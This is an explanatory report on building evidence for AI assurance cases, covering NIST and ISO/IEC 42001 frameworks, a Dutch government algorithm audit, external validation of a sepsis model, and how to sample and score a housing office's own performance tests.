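# Evidence for an AI Assurance Case: Performance Tests, Impact Assessments, Red-Team Results, Penetration Tests and Independent Assessments

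## What an assurance case is and where evidence fits

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety, but the same form works for security, fairness or accuracy. An organisation that uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system may have to make such a case to its board, a regulator or the public. According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), developers use the case to check their own work, outside evaluators use it to decide whether to approve the system, and operators use it to learn why, and under what conditions, they can trust the system.

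The practice began in the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted safety cases in 1965, after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). Regulators had previously prescribed how to build a plant. Now they set goals and left the operator to show how the plant met them, reasoning that the operator knew the technology best and that detailed rules would always lag behind it. Other industries followed, usually after a disaster: offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham train crash, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Critics say there is little evidence that safety cases make anything safer, and that the cases can become a paperwork exercise.

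Many writers still cite the definition in the UK's Defence Standard 00-56, under which the system must be acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". An assurance case therefore applies to a particular use in a particular environment, and a product's quality alone does not give it one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) stresses that engineers in these industries start the case at the design stage and maintain it until they retire the system.

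An assurance case needs an argument as well as tests because nobody can test enough to rule out the worst hazards. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) works through the figures for airliners, where a catastrophic failure may occur no more than about once in a billion hours of flight. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it survives another n hours is only about 50%. The tests would therefore have to run for around a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Regulators still certify aircraft, and the safety record supports their decisions, because engineers have well-founded confidence in the design before testing begins. Most claims about office software are far less demanding, so tests can provide more of the support for them, though not all of it.

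### Claim, argument, evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that links those facts to the claim. These terms are standard, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Australian science agency CSIRO, applies them to AI.

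A medical example from *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) shows how a claim, evidence and an argument fit together. Suppose the claim is that a program can examine photographs of the back of the eye and detect diabetic damage to the retina that is serious enough to refer to a specialist. The evidence is a 2016 study by Gulshan and colleagues, which ran a program on stored photographs and compared its answers with ophthalmologists' gradings. The program correctly identified most of the diseased eyes and most of the healthy ones. The argument is that the disease leaves visible marks on the retina and doctors define it partly by those marks, so a program that agrees with the doctors about the photographs is detecting the disease. Without this argument, the study shows only that the program's answers usually match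 the doctors' gradings.

If the claim is instead "this program can decide which patients at our clinic to refer", the same evidence is no longer enough to support it. The clinic's cameras may be worse, its patients may differ from those in the study, and a photograph leaves out the rest of the patient's history. Mukundan and colleagues would let an institution rely on the program within the scope that the evidence supports, and would ask for new evidence beyond it.

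### From a result to a claim

Bloomfield and Rushby insist on separating two steps in the argument from a test result to a useful claim. The first step goes from the evidence to a claim about "something measured": that this test took place, in this way, with these results. The second goes from that claim to one about "something useful", meaning the property people care about, and it needs a theory of why the measurement bears on that property.

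Their illustration comes from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to put armour on its planes and had counted the bullet holes in those that came back. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot, the fuel system 1.55 and the engine 1.11, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The counts were accurate, but every plane in the sample had survived, so they showed where a plane could take damage and still fly home. Planes with badly damaged engines had mostly not returned, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the parts with the fewest holes.

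The same mistake is easy to make with AI systems. Mukundan and colleagues describe a hiring model that predicts how long employees stay in a job. An employer reads a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. The forecast may be accurate, but it doesn't establish poor diligence, because how long people stay also depends on working conditions and on what other jobs are available. More records of the same kind would not solve the problem, because any number of accounts of an unobserved trait can fit them equally well. Choosing among those accounts requires a different kind of evidence, or an assumption that somebody is prepared to defend. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which deals with data collected from systems already in operation, therefore treats the central question as which claim a measurement supports, and under what conditions and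 assumptions, rather than what score the system got.

Even a relevant result can weigh very little. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, which goes back to the codebreaking work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing, compares how probable the evidence E would be if the claim C were true with how probable it would be if C were false:

weight = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

If sound and faulty systems both pass a test 90% of the time, the ratio of their pass rates is 1, its logarithm is 0, and a pass is no evidence that a system is sound. If sound systems pass 90% of the time but faulty ones only 9%, the ratio is 10 and a pass is considerable evidence. The denominator, the pass rate of faulty systems, is the awkward part because the tester has to ask how often the test would miss the fault.

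That requires evidence about the test itself. In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly distinguish direct evidence, which shows that the software meets the goal, from backing evidence, which shows that the direct evidence is soundly based. Their examples of backing evidence are staff competence and records proving that the version analysed is the version delivered. They expect nearly every bottom-level claim in a case to need both kinds.

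*A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, by Hawkins and Kelly, describes how passed tests can mislead. It uses "primary" where Weaver and colleagues use "direct". The testers may lack the skill to design adequate tests, the developers may have tested their own work, or the tools may wrongly report success. Perhaps the worst case is a test whose expected answer is wrong, because the system then passes even though the required function is missing. Most of these problems concern the first step. Backing can also support the second step, for instance by explaining why test data that did not come from the real system still resemble the data that system will receive.

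### Developers and deployers

The developer of an AI system builds the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system. In the aircraft industry, the whole assurance case is built around one aeroplane. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. They explain that hazards lie in a system's surroundings. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know what those surroundings will be, so whoever builds the application has to analyse the hazards. Mukundan and colleagues likewise say that an institution relying on a system's output has to justify its claim with evidence that covers the people, circumstances and workflows involved in its use of the system.

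This leaves the deployer responsible for much of the argument but with little access to the model. A developer can inspect the model's parameters, its training data and the full record of its safety tests. A typical deployer has some documentation and a paid connection to the model, through which it can send text and read the output. It may not control which model it is using. Lee and colleagues note that outside suppliers change their models without notice, and the deployer's evidence may then describe a system that is no longer running.

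ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator that is currently under review, says a vendor can offer its own claims, arguments and evidence in advance, and the deployer can judge whether they meet its needs. This is useful, but the vendor's evidence will mostly concern the vendor's test conditions. The deployer has the real cases and employs the people who will act on the output, so it is usually the only party that can finish the second step.

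### Kinds of evidence

*Assessing AI*, Bogen's (2025) survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, found that people use "auditing", "impact assessment", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. Red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave, has two different aims. Some red teams look for unforeseen harms, which requires a broad mix of testers who are free to choose what to try. Others check whether a particular safeguard holds, which requires specialists and perhaps a fixed protocol. "Audit" can mean checking a company's procedures against a list of requirements, or measuring unequal outcomes that somebody might later challenge in court. A buyer therefore learns very little from hearing only that a vendor has "red-teamed" or "audited" its model.

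Bogen classifies assessments by their scope and their independence. Scope runs from open exploration, such as interviews with people a system may affect, to measuring one defined quantity against a benchmark. Independence runs from a company examining itself to outsiders the company cannot direct. Scope and independence vary separately, so a company's assessment of itself can be narrow and one by outsiders can be exploratory. Bogen also wants evaluators to set the range of acceptable results before they run a test, so that they can't adjust it afterwards to fit what they found.

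Lee and colleagues sort evidence into seven families by how it is produced. A deployer with only a connection to the model can produce evidence in only some of these families.

| Family | What it consists of | Can such a deployer produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Tests, including stress tests and red-teaming; studies with users | Yes |
| Comparative | The same measurement on the AI system and on people or an older system | Yes, often against its own staff |
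| Model-based | Calculated estimates of risk, for example from simulations | Partly, if it has data to calibrate them |
| Expert-derived | Structured judgement, scenario exercises, forecasts | Yes |
| Formal | Mathematical proof that a property holds | Hardly for the model; sometimes for the software around it |
| Operational | Logs, monitoring reports and approval records from real use | Yes, once the system is running |
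| Mechanistic | Analysis of the model's inner workings | Rarely, without access to its parameters |

The table does not list some familiar kinds of evidence by name. A penetration test, in which authorised testers try to break into a system, is empirical evidence. An impact assessment, which studies whom a system could affect and how, draws largely on expert judgement and is useful mainly for suggesting which claims to test. Evidence of any of the seven types in the table can be independent or not. Lee and colleagues list independence alongside coverage, recency, reproducibility and representativeness as grounds for judging an item of evidence. In the 112 studies they reviewed, many of the cases did not give this information. Red-team results and audit documents were common, but often with no indication of how independent or recent they were. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims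 to monitoring after launch.

### A housing office and its four claims

Imagine a housing office that receives 40,000 applications a year. An AI assistant summarises each application, with its supporting letters and forms, and advises on how much priority the applicant should have. A housing officer then decides. The office did not build the underlying model, so it is a deployer with the limited view just described. Its case for using the assistant rests on four claims:

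1. The summaries omit a decisive fact in at most 2% of cases.
2. The advice does not disadvantage protected groups.
3. Text planted in applicants' documents cannot steer the assistant.
4. Outsiders cannot reach the records.

The first claim is the easiest to test because it includes a number. Two percent of 40,000 is 800 households a year whose summaries may lack the fact that should have decided their case. Direct evidence would come from comparing summaries with the full files. Backing evidence would have to show that the reviewers can spot omissions and that they agree on which facts are decisive. The second claim cannot be tested yet because nobody has said which groups to compare or how large a difference counts as a disadvantage.

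The third and fourth claims are that something cannot happen, which tests alone can't prove. Hawkins and Kelly quote Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 observation that tests can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The office can argue partly from design, for example by showing that the assistant has no means of changing a record, whatever instructions an applicant's letter contains. Or it can weaken the claim to something that tests could support. Hawkins and Kelly allow this, but warn that the larger claim above it may then lack support.

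Another gap lies between the four claims and the conclusion that the office should use the assistant. When a case splits one claim into several, Bloomfield and Rushby require an additional claim that the parts cover the whole. For hazards, this means that somebody has identified all of them and considered them both singly and in combination. Even if all four claims were true, busy officers might stop opening the files and just adopt the assistant's advice.

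## What a framework promises and what a test shows

The housing office could start its case from a published framework for managing AI. Governments and standards bodies publish these frameworks, which set out outcomes an organisation should achieve or practices it should follow. A vendor or consultant may offer to show that the office follows one. A framework contains no measurements of the office's own assistant, so the office still has to work out how far following it would support the four claims in its case.

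### Outcomes in the NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's standards and measurement agency. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary, and organisations of any size in any sector can use it. Its core sorts outcomes into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the system's purpose and context, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers responding to risks.

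Measure has 22 entries. Under entry 2.3, an organisation measures the system's performance and demonstrates it "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". Entry 2.5 begins, "The AI system to be deployed is demonstrated to be valid and reliable." An assurance case needs results of this kind, but neither entry specifies which cases to test, what counts as an error or how many errors are too many.

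Entry 2.6 comes closest to setting a pass mark. It requires the organisation to show that the system is safe and that its remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", meaning the risk the organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. Organisations take that tolerance from laws or sector rules where these exist and otherwise choose a reasonable one themselves, since NIST does not set one. For example, an assistant that omitted decisive facts in 8% of cases would, on that measure, fail entry 2.6 at an office that tolerates 2% and pass at one that tolerates 10%.

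Other entries require less, such as entry 2.11, which requires only that the organisation evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. An office that found and documented a large disadvantage for disabled applicants would meet that requirement. NIST intends organisations to go further, since the Manage function includes deciding whether to go ahead with the system at all. Still, a board that sees a tick beside entry 2.11 learns only that somebody did an evaluation, not what the results were.

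NIST has good reason to leave the numbers out, since it regards acceptable risk as highly dependent on the application, and no single error rate would suit both a spelling aid and a medical device. It also says that the actions in the framework's core are not a checklist and that users may select only some of the categories. An organization that says it follows the NIST framework may therefore be following all of it or only a small part.

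It may soon also be unclear which edition the phrase refers to. NIST is revising the framework, partly because the White House told it in a July 2025 plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. An assurance case that relies on the framework should name the edition and entries it uses.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard published in 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. An organisation can hire an outside body to check whether it meets the standard, and it receives a certificate if it does. A vendor may well feature that certificate prominently in its sales material.

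The certificate covers a management system, which is an arrangement of people and procedures, not a piece of software. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), identical to the international text, defines it as a "set of interrelated or interacting elements of an organization" that establish policies, objectives and the processes for achieving them. The standard has clauses on leadership, risk assessment, impact assessment, staff competence, monitoring, internal audit and corrective action. The organisation sets its own AI objectives, and the standard, by design, gives no specific guidance on how to run the processes.

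A buyer can misread the word "performance". In the standard, it covers both the results of using AI systems and the results of the management system itself. A vendor that had completed all its planned reviews could truthfully report good performance, and a buyer might think this meant the product was accurate.

Under ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), the certifier certifies the management system, and a mark of conformity on an AI product or service requires other standards. The certifier must also have insurance or an equivalent, which covers only damage from breaches of organisational obligations, not product liability. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* makes the same distinction when it contrasts the standard's focus on organisational practices with the European Union's AI Act,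 which targets individual systems.

For the housing office, it also matters whose management system the certificate covers. The standard allows an organisation to include only some of its departments, so a vendor's certificate might not cover the team that builds the assistant. It would not cover the housing officers who read the summaries, because the vendor does not employ them.

### From "valid and reliable" to a test

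The office has to turn entry 2.5 into a claim that could prove false before using it in its case. NIST takes its definitions of validation and reliability from international standards. Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, "for a given time interval, under given conditions". The office has to specify the requirements, use, period and conditions itself, because the definitions don't.

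NIST offers some help in a companion guide, the Playbook. Its chapter on measurement, NIST's *Measure*, suggests defining acceptable limits for performance and choosing tests that show whether the system works as claimed. It also suggests recording the measures that the organisation considered and rejected, which makes it harder to report only the flattering ones. For the summaries, the office might proceed as follows:

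1. It names the system: the assistant with its present model version, its standing instructions and the software that reads scanned letters. A change to any of these produces a different system.
2. It names the population, which is every application it received in the past twelve months, including the handwritten ones.
3. It chooses a measure. A summary fails if it leaves out a decisive fact, meaning one that would have changed the applicant's priority.
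4. It sets the acceptance threshold at 2%, the figure in its first claim.

Entry 2.5 is now a claim about one part of the assistant's work: "This version of the assistant omits a decisive fact from at most 2% of its summaries of applications like last year's." The 2% does not come from the framework, so the office has to defend it another way, perhaps by checking how often its staff omit such facts from their own summaries. NIST lists the need for a human baseline among the difficulties of measuring AI risk, because people and AI systems perform tasks differently.

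The office draws 1,000 applications at random. Two experienced officers read each full file and write down the decisive facts before they see the summary, so that it can't influence their list. They then check whether the summary includes each fact. At a true omission rate of 2%, about 20 summaries would fail, but a lucky sample could contain fewer. The office therefore decides in advance to accept no more than 12 failures. An assistant with a true omission rate of 2% would then pass only about 4% of the time, while one with a true rate of 1% would pass about 79% of the time.

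If the officers find 9 failures, the claim holds. If they find 31, it does not, and the office has to improve the assistant, reject it or make a narrower claim. If most of the failures involved handwriting, for example, the office might decide to use the assistant only for typed applications. That would be reasonable, but the office would need to test the new claim on a fresh sample, because the first sample suggested it.

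A pass would still leave much of entry 2.5 undone, because the entry contains several claims that each need their own test. The assistant also advises on priority, and good summaries don't show that the advice is good. Reliability concerns performance over time, but the sample covers only one version of the assistant. Under the entry's second sentence, organisations should also document how far their results extend beyond the conditions in which the system was developed. If last year's applications included none in Polish, the office should record that it has no evidence about applications in Polish.

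### The argument from compliance

It would be much easier to skip this work and argue from the framework directly:

1. This system follows the framework.
2. Systems that follow the framework are acceptably safe.
3. Therefore this system is acceptably safe.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. In aviation, the second premise is supported because the regulations contain detailed technical requirements and the safety record supports their effectiveness. The AI frameworks are much newer and much less specific. In the 2023 edition, NIST deferred evaluating the framework's effectiveness, including how to measure whether it makes AI systems more trustworthy. It encouraged users to check periodically whether the framework had improved how they managed risk. The document therefore contains no evidence for the second premise.

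If "follows" means carrying out the recommended activities, such as assigning responsibilities, assessing risks, running evaluations and writing up the results, the second premise is doubtful, because an office could do all this and still have an assistant that leaves out decisive facts. If it means achieving every outcome, including entry 2.5, the second premise is almost true by definition, provided that the organisation's risk tolerance is sensible. But then the office can establish the first premise only by demonstrating that the assistant is valid and reliable, which requires tests like the one on the 1,000 applications. On either reading, the office can't use the framework to avoid testing.

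Good and Turing's ratio compares how often sound and faulty systems would produce the same evidence. If, to use invented figures, 80% of organisations with sound systems and 60% of those with faulty ones hold a certificate, the ratio is about 1.3. Someone who thought a system was equally likely to be sound or faulty would move from 50% to 57% confidence that it was sound on learning of the certificate. The omission test is stronger evidence, because an assistant with a 1% omission rate is about 20 times as likely to pass as one with a 2% rate. After a pass, someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would move from 50% to about 95% confidence in the lower one. However, the test bears on only one claim in the case, while the certificate bears slightly on all of them.

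Researchers could replace the invented figures by measuring the same kinds of failure in organisations that follow a framework and those that don't. They would have to interpret the results carefully, because a conscientious organisation may both seek a certificate and build a better system, without the certificate causing the improvement.

Process evidence can establish how the office will behave after a test, which no test of the assistant can do. If the test on the 1,000 applications took place in March and the vendor replaces the model in June, the board will want to know that somebody will notice, repeat the test and withdraw the assistant if it fails. An organisation whose management system meets ISO/IEC 42001 has arrangements for monitoring, internal audit and corrective action. The certifier also makes further checks after the first certificate and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

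This reply is right but incomplete. Claims about the future need process evidence, and so does much of the backing evidence described earlier, such as proof of the testers' competence. But an office can carefully repeat a bad test. If its officers overlook the same kinds of omission every quarter, repeating the test won't reveal those omissions.

A procedure for retesting is also a promise, and the office has to show that it follows the procedure. The best evidence would be a log giving the date of each model update, the date of the retest that followed and what the office did about any failures. When process evidence of this sort is favorable, it is stronger than a policy document, because an auditor could have found an update that nobody tested.

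Lee and colleagues propose a review process for AI safety cases that allows for both kinds of evidence. The reviewer could check a case against standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, but would also verify that the evidence is authentic and assess whether the system's safeguards still work.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

All this assumes that the first premise is true and that organisations do what the rules require. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines how the Dutch government spends money and carries out policy, looked into this in 2022. The government had no set of basic requirements for its algorithms, so the Court first had to develop one in consultation with government organisations. It published the requirements with its study *Understanding algorithms* (2021), which concluded that the government recognised the importance of privacy but took little account of ethics.

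For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit chose algorithms that were in use, differed in type and came from different areas of government. It also looked for those with a large effect on citizens and businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use. Some were simple programs that helped staff with routine tasks, while others partly automated decisions such as who should receive housing benefit. The auditors examined, among other things, who was responsible for each algorithm, whether anyone checked it for bias, how it affected data protection and who could access it.

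Three of the nine met all the basic requirements. As the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports, one of them decided whether applicants were medically fit to drive, another matched traffic fines to vehicle registration numbers and the third checked benefit payments. The other six failed for various reasons:

| Organisation | What its algorithm was for | What the auditors found |
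|---|---|---|
| Police | Forecasting where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
| Migration directorate | Checking whether a foreign national is already registered | Outsourced, with no agreement on who was responsible for what |
| National Office for Identity Data | Assessing the quality of passport photographs | The same lack of agreement; no independent means of verifying the algorithm's assessments; no study of the data protection consequences |
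| Netherlands Enterprise Agency, benefits department of the tax authority, and Social Insurance Bank | COVID-19 business support, housing benefit and state pensions | Weak general IT controls |

Six of the nine organisations did not know which members of staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

The passport case is closest to the housing office's position. An outside supplier had developed and managed the algorithm, and the government body using it could not tell for itself whether the assessments were correct. The Court warned that this could lead to discrimination, for example if the algorithm rejected good photographs of some people more often than those of others. A contract that required the supplier to provide test results, or allowed the office to run its own tests, would have helped. The Court recommended that organisations buying algorithms document their agreements with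 suppliers and keep checking that suppliers comply.

The result shows that a deployer should not take the first premise for granted, even in public bodies with a legal duty to treat people fairly. The nine algorithms were not a random sample, though, so we cannot conclude that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would have failed. The audit is weaker evidence about the second premise, because the reported failures are mostly missing checks and weak controls, and the Court did not report how often each algorithm was wrong. The police system, which nobody had checked for bias, may have been unbiased, and the driving algorithm may have misjudged some applicants even though it met the requirements.

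The organisations' reactions are relevant to the argument that good processes lead to corrections. The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. The Court nevertheless called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying, because they seemed at odds with the state secretary's intentions. It also pointed out that switching off an algorithm has drawbacks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one for personal budget applications, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

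The Court returned to the subject in 2024, when it counted the government's AI systems (DutchNews, *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk*, 2024). It found 433 systems that the government was using or had tested, including 120 in regular use. Around half had not been properly assessed for risks, and only 5% were in the official register of algorithms. The Court surveyed how far the government had assessed its systems, so its findings can't show whether the assessed ones worked better.

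### Frameworks that specify tests

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for UK government departments, is meant to connect outcomes with tests. It separates three activities that official documents often treat as one. Testing produces evidence about the whole system, evaluation interprets that evidence in context, with a focus on the AI model, and assurance gives people grounds for confidence in the result.

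The framework lists 21 quality attributes and suggests how to examine each one. For reliability, departments can run stress tests and deliberately introduce faults. For fairness, they can look for skewed data and check outcomes against equality law. For autonomy, they can push the system beyond its intended limits and see whether it hands control to a person. A table shows when each attribute needs attention across seven stages, from planning to monitoring.

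Departments also set performance targets at the planning stage, before anyone has a score to defend. A later example reports a model's accuracy as 92% against a target of 90%. This claim is testable, because a score of 88% would have counted as a failure. But it is not yet evidence about a department's own service, because the 92% comes from development data held back from training, which may be cleaner than the letters that arrive in the post. The framework elsewhere tells departments to test in conditions that reflect real use.

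Some of the other examples are looser. In one, a model misses 5% of the cases it should catch in one group of people and 9% in another. Under the guidance, teams should note any correction made if such figures fall outside the acceptable range, but the example doesn't give a range, so a team could decide that a gap of four percentage points was acceptable after seeing it. Some attributes may never produce a number. To examine accountability, for instance, departments trace who is responsible for decisions and review how the project is governed, which is closer to an audit of documents than to a test.

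Departments can adapt the framework to their needs, as it is explicitly not a checklist or a rigid standard. They should match the depth of testing to the possible harm, so a typo-correction tool needs only light checks, while a system that determines people's legal rights needs exhaustive ones. This is sensible, but it means that a reader of an assurance case can't tell from "we used the UK framework" which tests took place, so the case has to include the targets and the results.

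In its ARIA 0.1 pilot evaluation, NIST (2025) combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing. It used expert annotators' judgements and human testers' impressions as indicators of the AI systems' broader characteristics. Using them this way needs its own justification, because a tester may have a good impression of an assistant that has left out something important.

In August 2026 NIST followed this with a draft method for organisations that want to design their own evaluations. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, explains that an organisation starts with its own testing objectives, then assembles test events and tools that produce data on the qualities it wants to measure. NIST prefers this to one-size-fits-all tests, and the housing office would benefit, because no general test is likely to cover the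 decisive facts in housing applications. But the results are harder to compare. Two offices that evaluate the same assistant with different applications and different definitions of an omission may get very different scores, and neither could tell from the scores alone which office the assistant worked better for.

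## Performance tests on the deployer's own cases

A performance test runs a system on a set of cases and counts how often it does its job. In the housing office's test, two officers would each read all 1,000 applications at twenty minutes a file, which would take about 670 hours in total. The vendor may already have its own test results, so the office could reasonably ask why it should run another test.

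### A vendor's figure at a new site

Hospitals have faced the same question over sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to many American hospitals, supplied a model that scores how likely each patient is to develop it. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

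*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an area under the curve of 0.63. With the alert level set within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. A different alert level would have changed the balance between missed patients and false alarms, but not the area under the curve, which covers every possible level.

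Lyons and colleagues (2023) later tested the same model at nine hospitals in a single network and found areas under the curve from 0.55 to 0.73, so even a result from another hospital in the same network was a poor guide. Kamran and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), found an area under the curve of 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and around 0.5 when they also left out scores from after the doctors had begun to act. The model had apparently picked up signs that the doctors already suspected sepsis, so its scores were of little use as a warning.

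These studies concern one model of an older type, and they don't show how often vendors' figures fail to hold at other sites. But a new site can easily have different patients and records, and the vendor's measure may not match what the staff need from the system. The housing office has the same worries about its applicants, its scanned letters and what it counts as a decisive fact.

### Drawing the cases

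The office's claim is about last year's applications, so each one should have a known chance of entering the sample. The simplest way is to number them and let a computer pick at random. More convenient methods tend to leave out the difficult cases. Officers remember some files better than others, and a vendor's demonstration files will probably be tidy.

The office also has to keep the sample away from whoever is adjusting the assistant's instructions. The UK government framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* treats a score of 99% on training data but 85% on other data as a warning sign that the model may have memorised its examples. Similarly, an office that keeps rewriting the instructions until they work on the test files will get an inflated score.

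Random sampling, however, finds few rare cases. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) and found that about 0.51% of US conversations on the consumer app were about elections or voting. A random sample of 1,000 of those US conversations would contain about five on these topics, far too few to measure how well Claude answers voters.

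People who test chatbots on elections therefore have to collect the questions separately. Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, commissioned a test of seven chatbots and search tools before the November 2026 elections. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the researchers took their prompts from the most common Google autocomplete searches and kept the exact wording. Real people type these questions into a search box, but they may give a chatbot more detail about their own situation.

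The housing office is better placed because it has its own records and can draw extra cases of any kind it chooses. Suppose 5% of applications are handwritten. A random 1,000 would include only about 50 of them, so the office draws 800 typed applications and 200 handwritten ones. It finds 8 failures among the typed applications (1%) and 12 among the handwritten (6%). Adding them up gives 20 failures in 1,000, or 2%, but this overstates the overall rate because the sample contains four times too many handwritten applications. Weighting each rate by its real share gives

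0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 6% = 1.25%.

The overall figure is within the 2% limit. Still, about 120 of the 2,000 households who write by hand each year would have a summary that lacks a decisive fact, and the office should decide beforehand whether its limit applies to them separately. (The same question arises for protected groups, which an impact assessment would identify.)

The UK framework also suggests listing the expected scenarios with the number of test cases for each, and adding artificial cases where a rare scenario is critical. For example, if last year's files contain only three letters from applicants fleeing violence, the office could write twenty more. It should report the results on the invented letters separately, because they are not part of the real workload.

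### Scoring the answers

The office needs to define failure before anyone scores a summary, because the definition can affect the result more than the sample size does. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, ran another test of chatbots on voting questions in 2026. In its report, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 29% of the answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of these were only incomplete or unclear, and 12% of all answers could have seriously misled a voter. If the acceptance threshold were 15%, the chatbots would fail if every incomplete, inaccurate or outdated answer counted as a failure, but pass if only the seriously misleading ones did, so a tester who chose the definition after seeing the answers could get either result.

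The tester also needs a rule for counting missing answers. Gardner reports that 32% of the Spanish answers on voting were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. If the tester leaves these out of the count, a system can look accurate by not answering the difficult questions. For example, if an assistant produced 80 summaries from 100 applications, with one omission in those summaries, its omission rate would be 1.25%, even though 20 households would have no summary.

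Whether a fact is decisive depends on officers' judgement, and officers may disagree. Imagine that two of them score the same 400 summaries with these results:

| | Second officer: failure | Second officer: no failure |
|---|---|---|
| **First officer: failure** | 4 | 6 |
| **First officer: no failure** | 6 | 384 |

They agree on 388 summaries, or 97%, which sounds excellent. But failures are rare, so two officers who each flagged ten summaries at random would agree about 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this problem, measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the furthest it could:

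κ = (0.970 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 0.38 is poor for a test with legal consequences. In the table, at least one officer flagged 16 summaries, but both flagged only 4 of them. The omission rate is 1% if a failure needs both officers and 4% if one is enough, so whether the rate is within the office's 2% limit depends on which rule is used.

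The office could have a third officer settle the twelve disagreements under a rule written before the test. It should also find out why the officers disagreed. Perhaps one of them counts a pending eviction as decisive only when there is a court date. A clearer definition and a practice round on files outside the test would probably help.

Since reading is slow, many testers have another language model do the scoring. The office can use one if it knows how often the scoring model is wrong. Suppose the model catches half of the real omissions and wrongly flags 0.1% of sound summaries. If the assistant's true omission rate were 3%, the scoring model would report

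0.03 × 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.001 ≈ 1.6%,

and an assistant well over the limit would appear to be under it. With both error rates in hand, the office can run the sum backwards and recover the 3%.

Those error rates are hard to measure from a few cases. If officers have found six omissions and the scoring model catches five, its catch rate is 83%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. To narrow that range, the office can take 100 sound summaries, delete a decisive fact from each and count how many deletions the model catches. If it catches 80, the range is 71% to 87%. Deleted facts may be easier to spot than natural omissions, so this probably overstates the catch rate a little. The office can test human scorers the same way, and the results are backing evidence for the whole test. If the scoring model and the assistant are built on the same model, they may also miss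 the same facts.

### From a count to a range

Suppose the third officer confirms two of the twelve disputed failures, bringing the total to six in 400, or 1.5%. This is below the 2% limit, but it doesn't show that the assistant meets the limit, because another 400 applications could have produced a different count. An assistant that omitted decisive facts from exactly 2% of its summaries would have six or fewer failures in 400 about 31% of the time.

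A confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the count. For six failures in 400 cases, the exact 95% interval is about 0.6% to 3.2%. At a true rate of 3.2%, the office would see six or fewer failures only about 2.5% of the time, and at the lower end it would see six or more equally rarely. The interval includes rates both above and below the 2% limit, so the test doesn't show whether the assistant meets it. Nine failures in 1,000 cases would give an interval of about 0.4% to 1.7%, which is entirely under the limit.

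The pass mark for the sample therefore has to be stricter than the limit in the claim. The table gives the largest number of failures the office can accept if it wants an assistant with a true failure rate of 2% to pass no more than 5% of the time.

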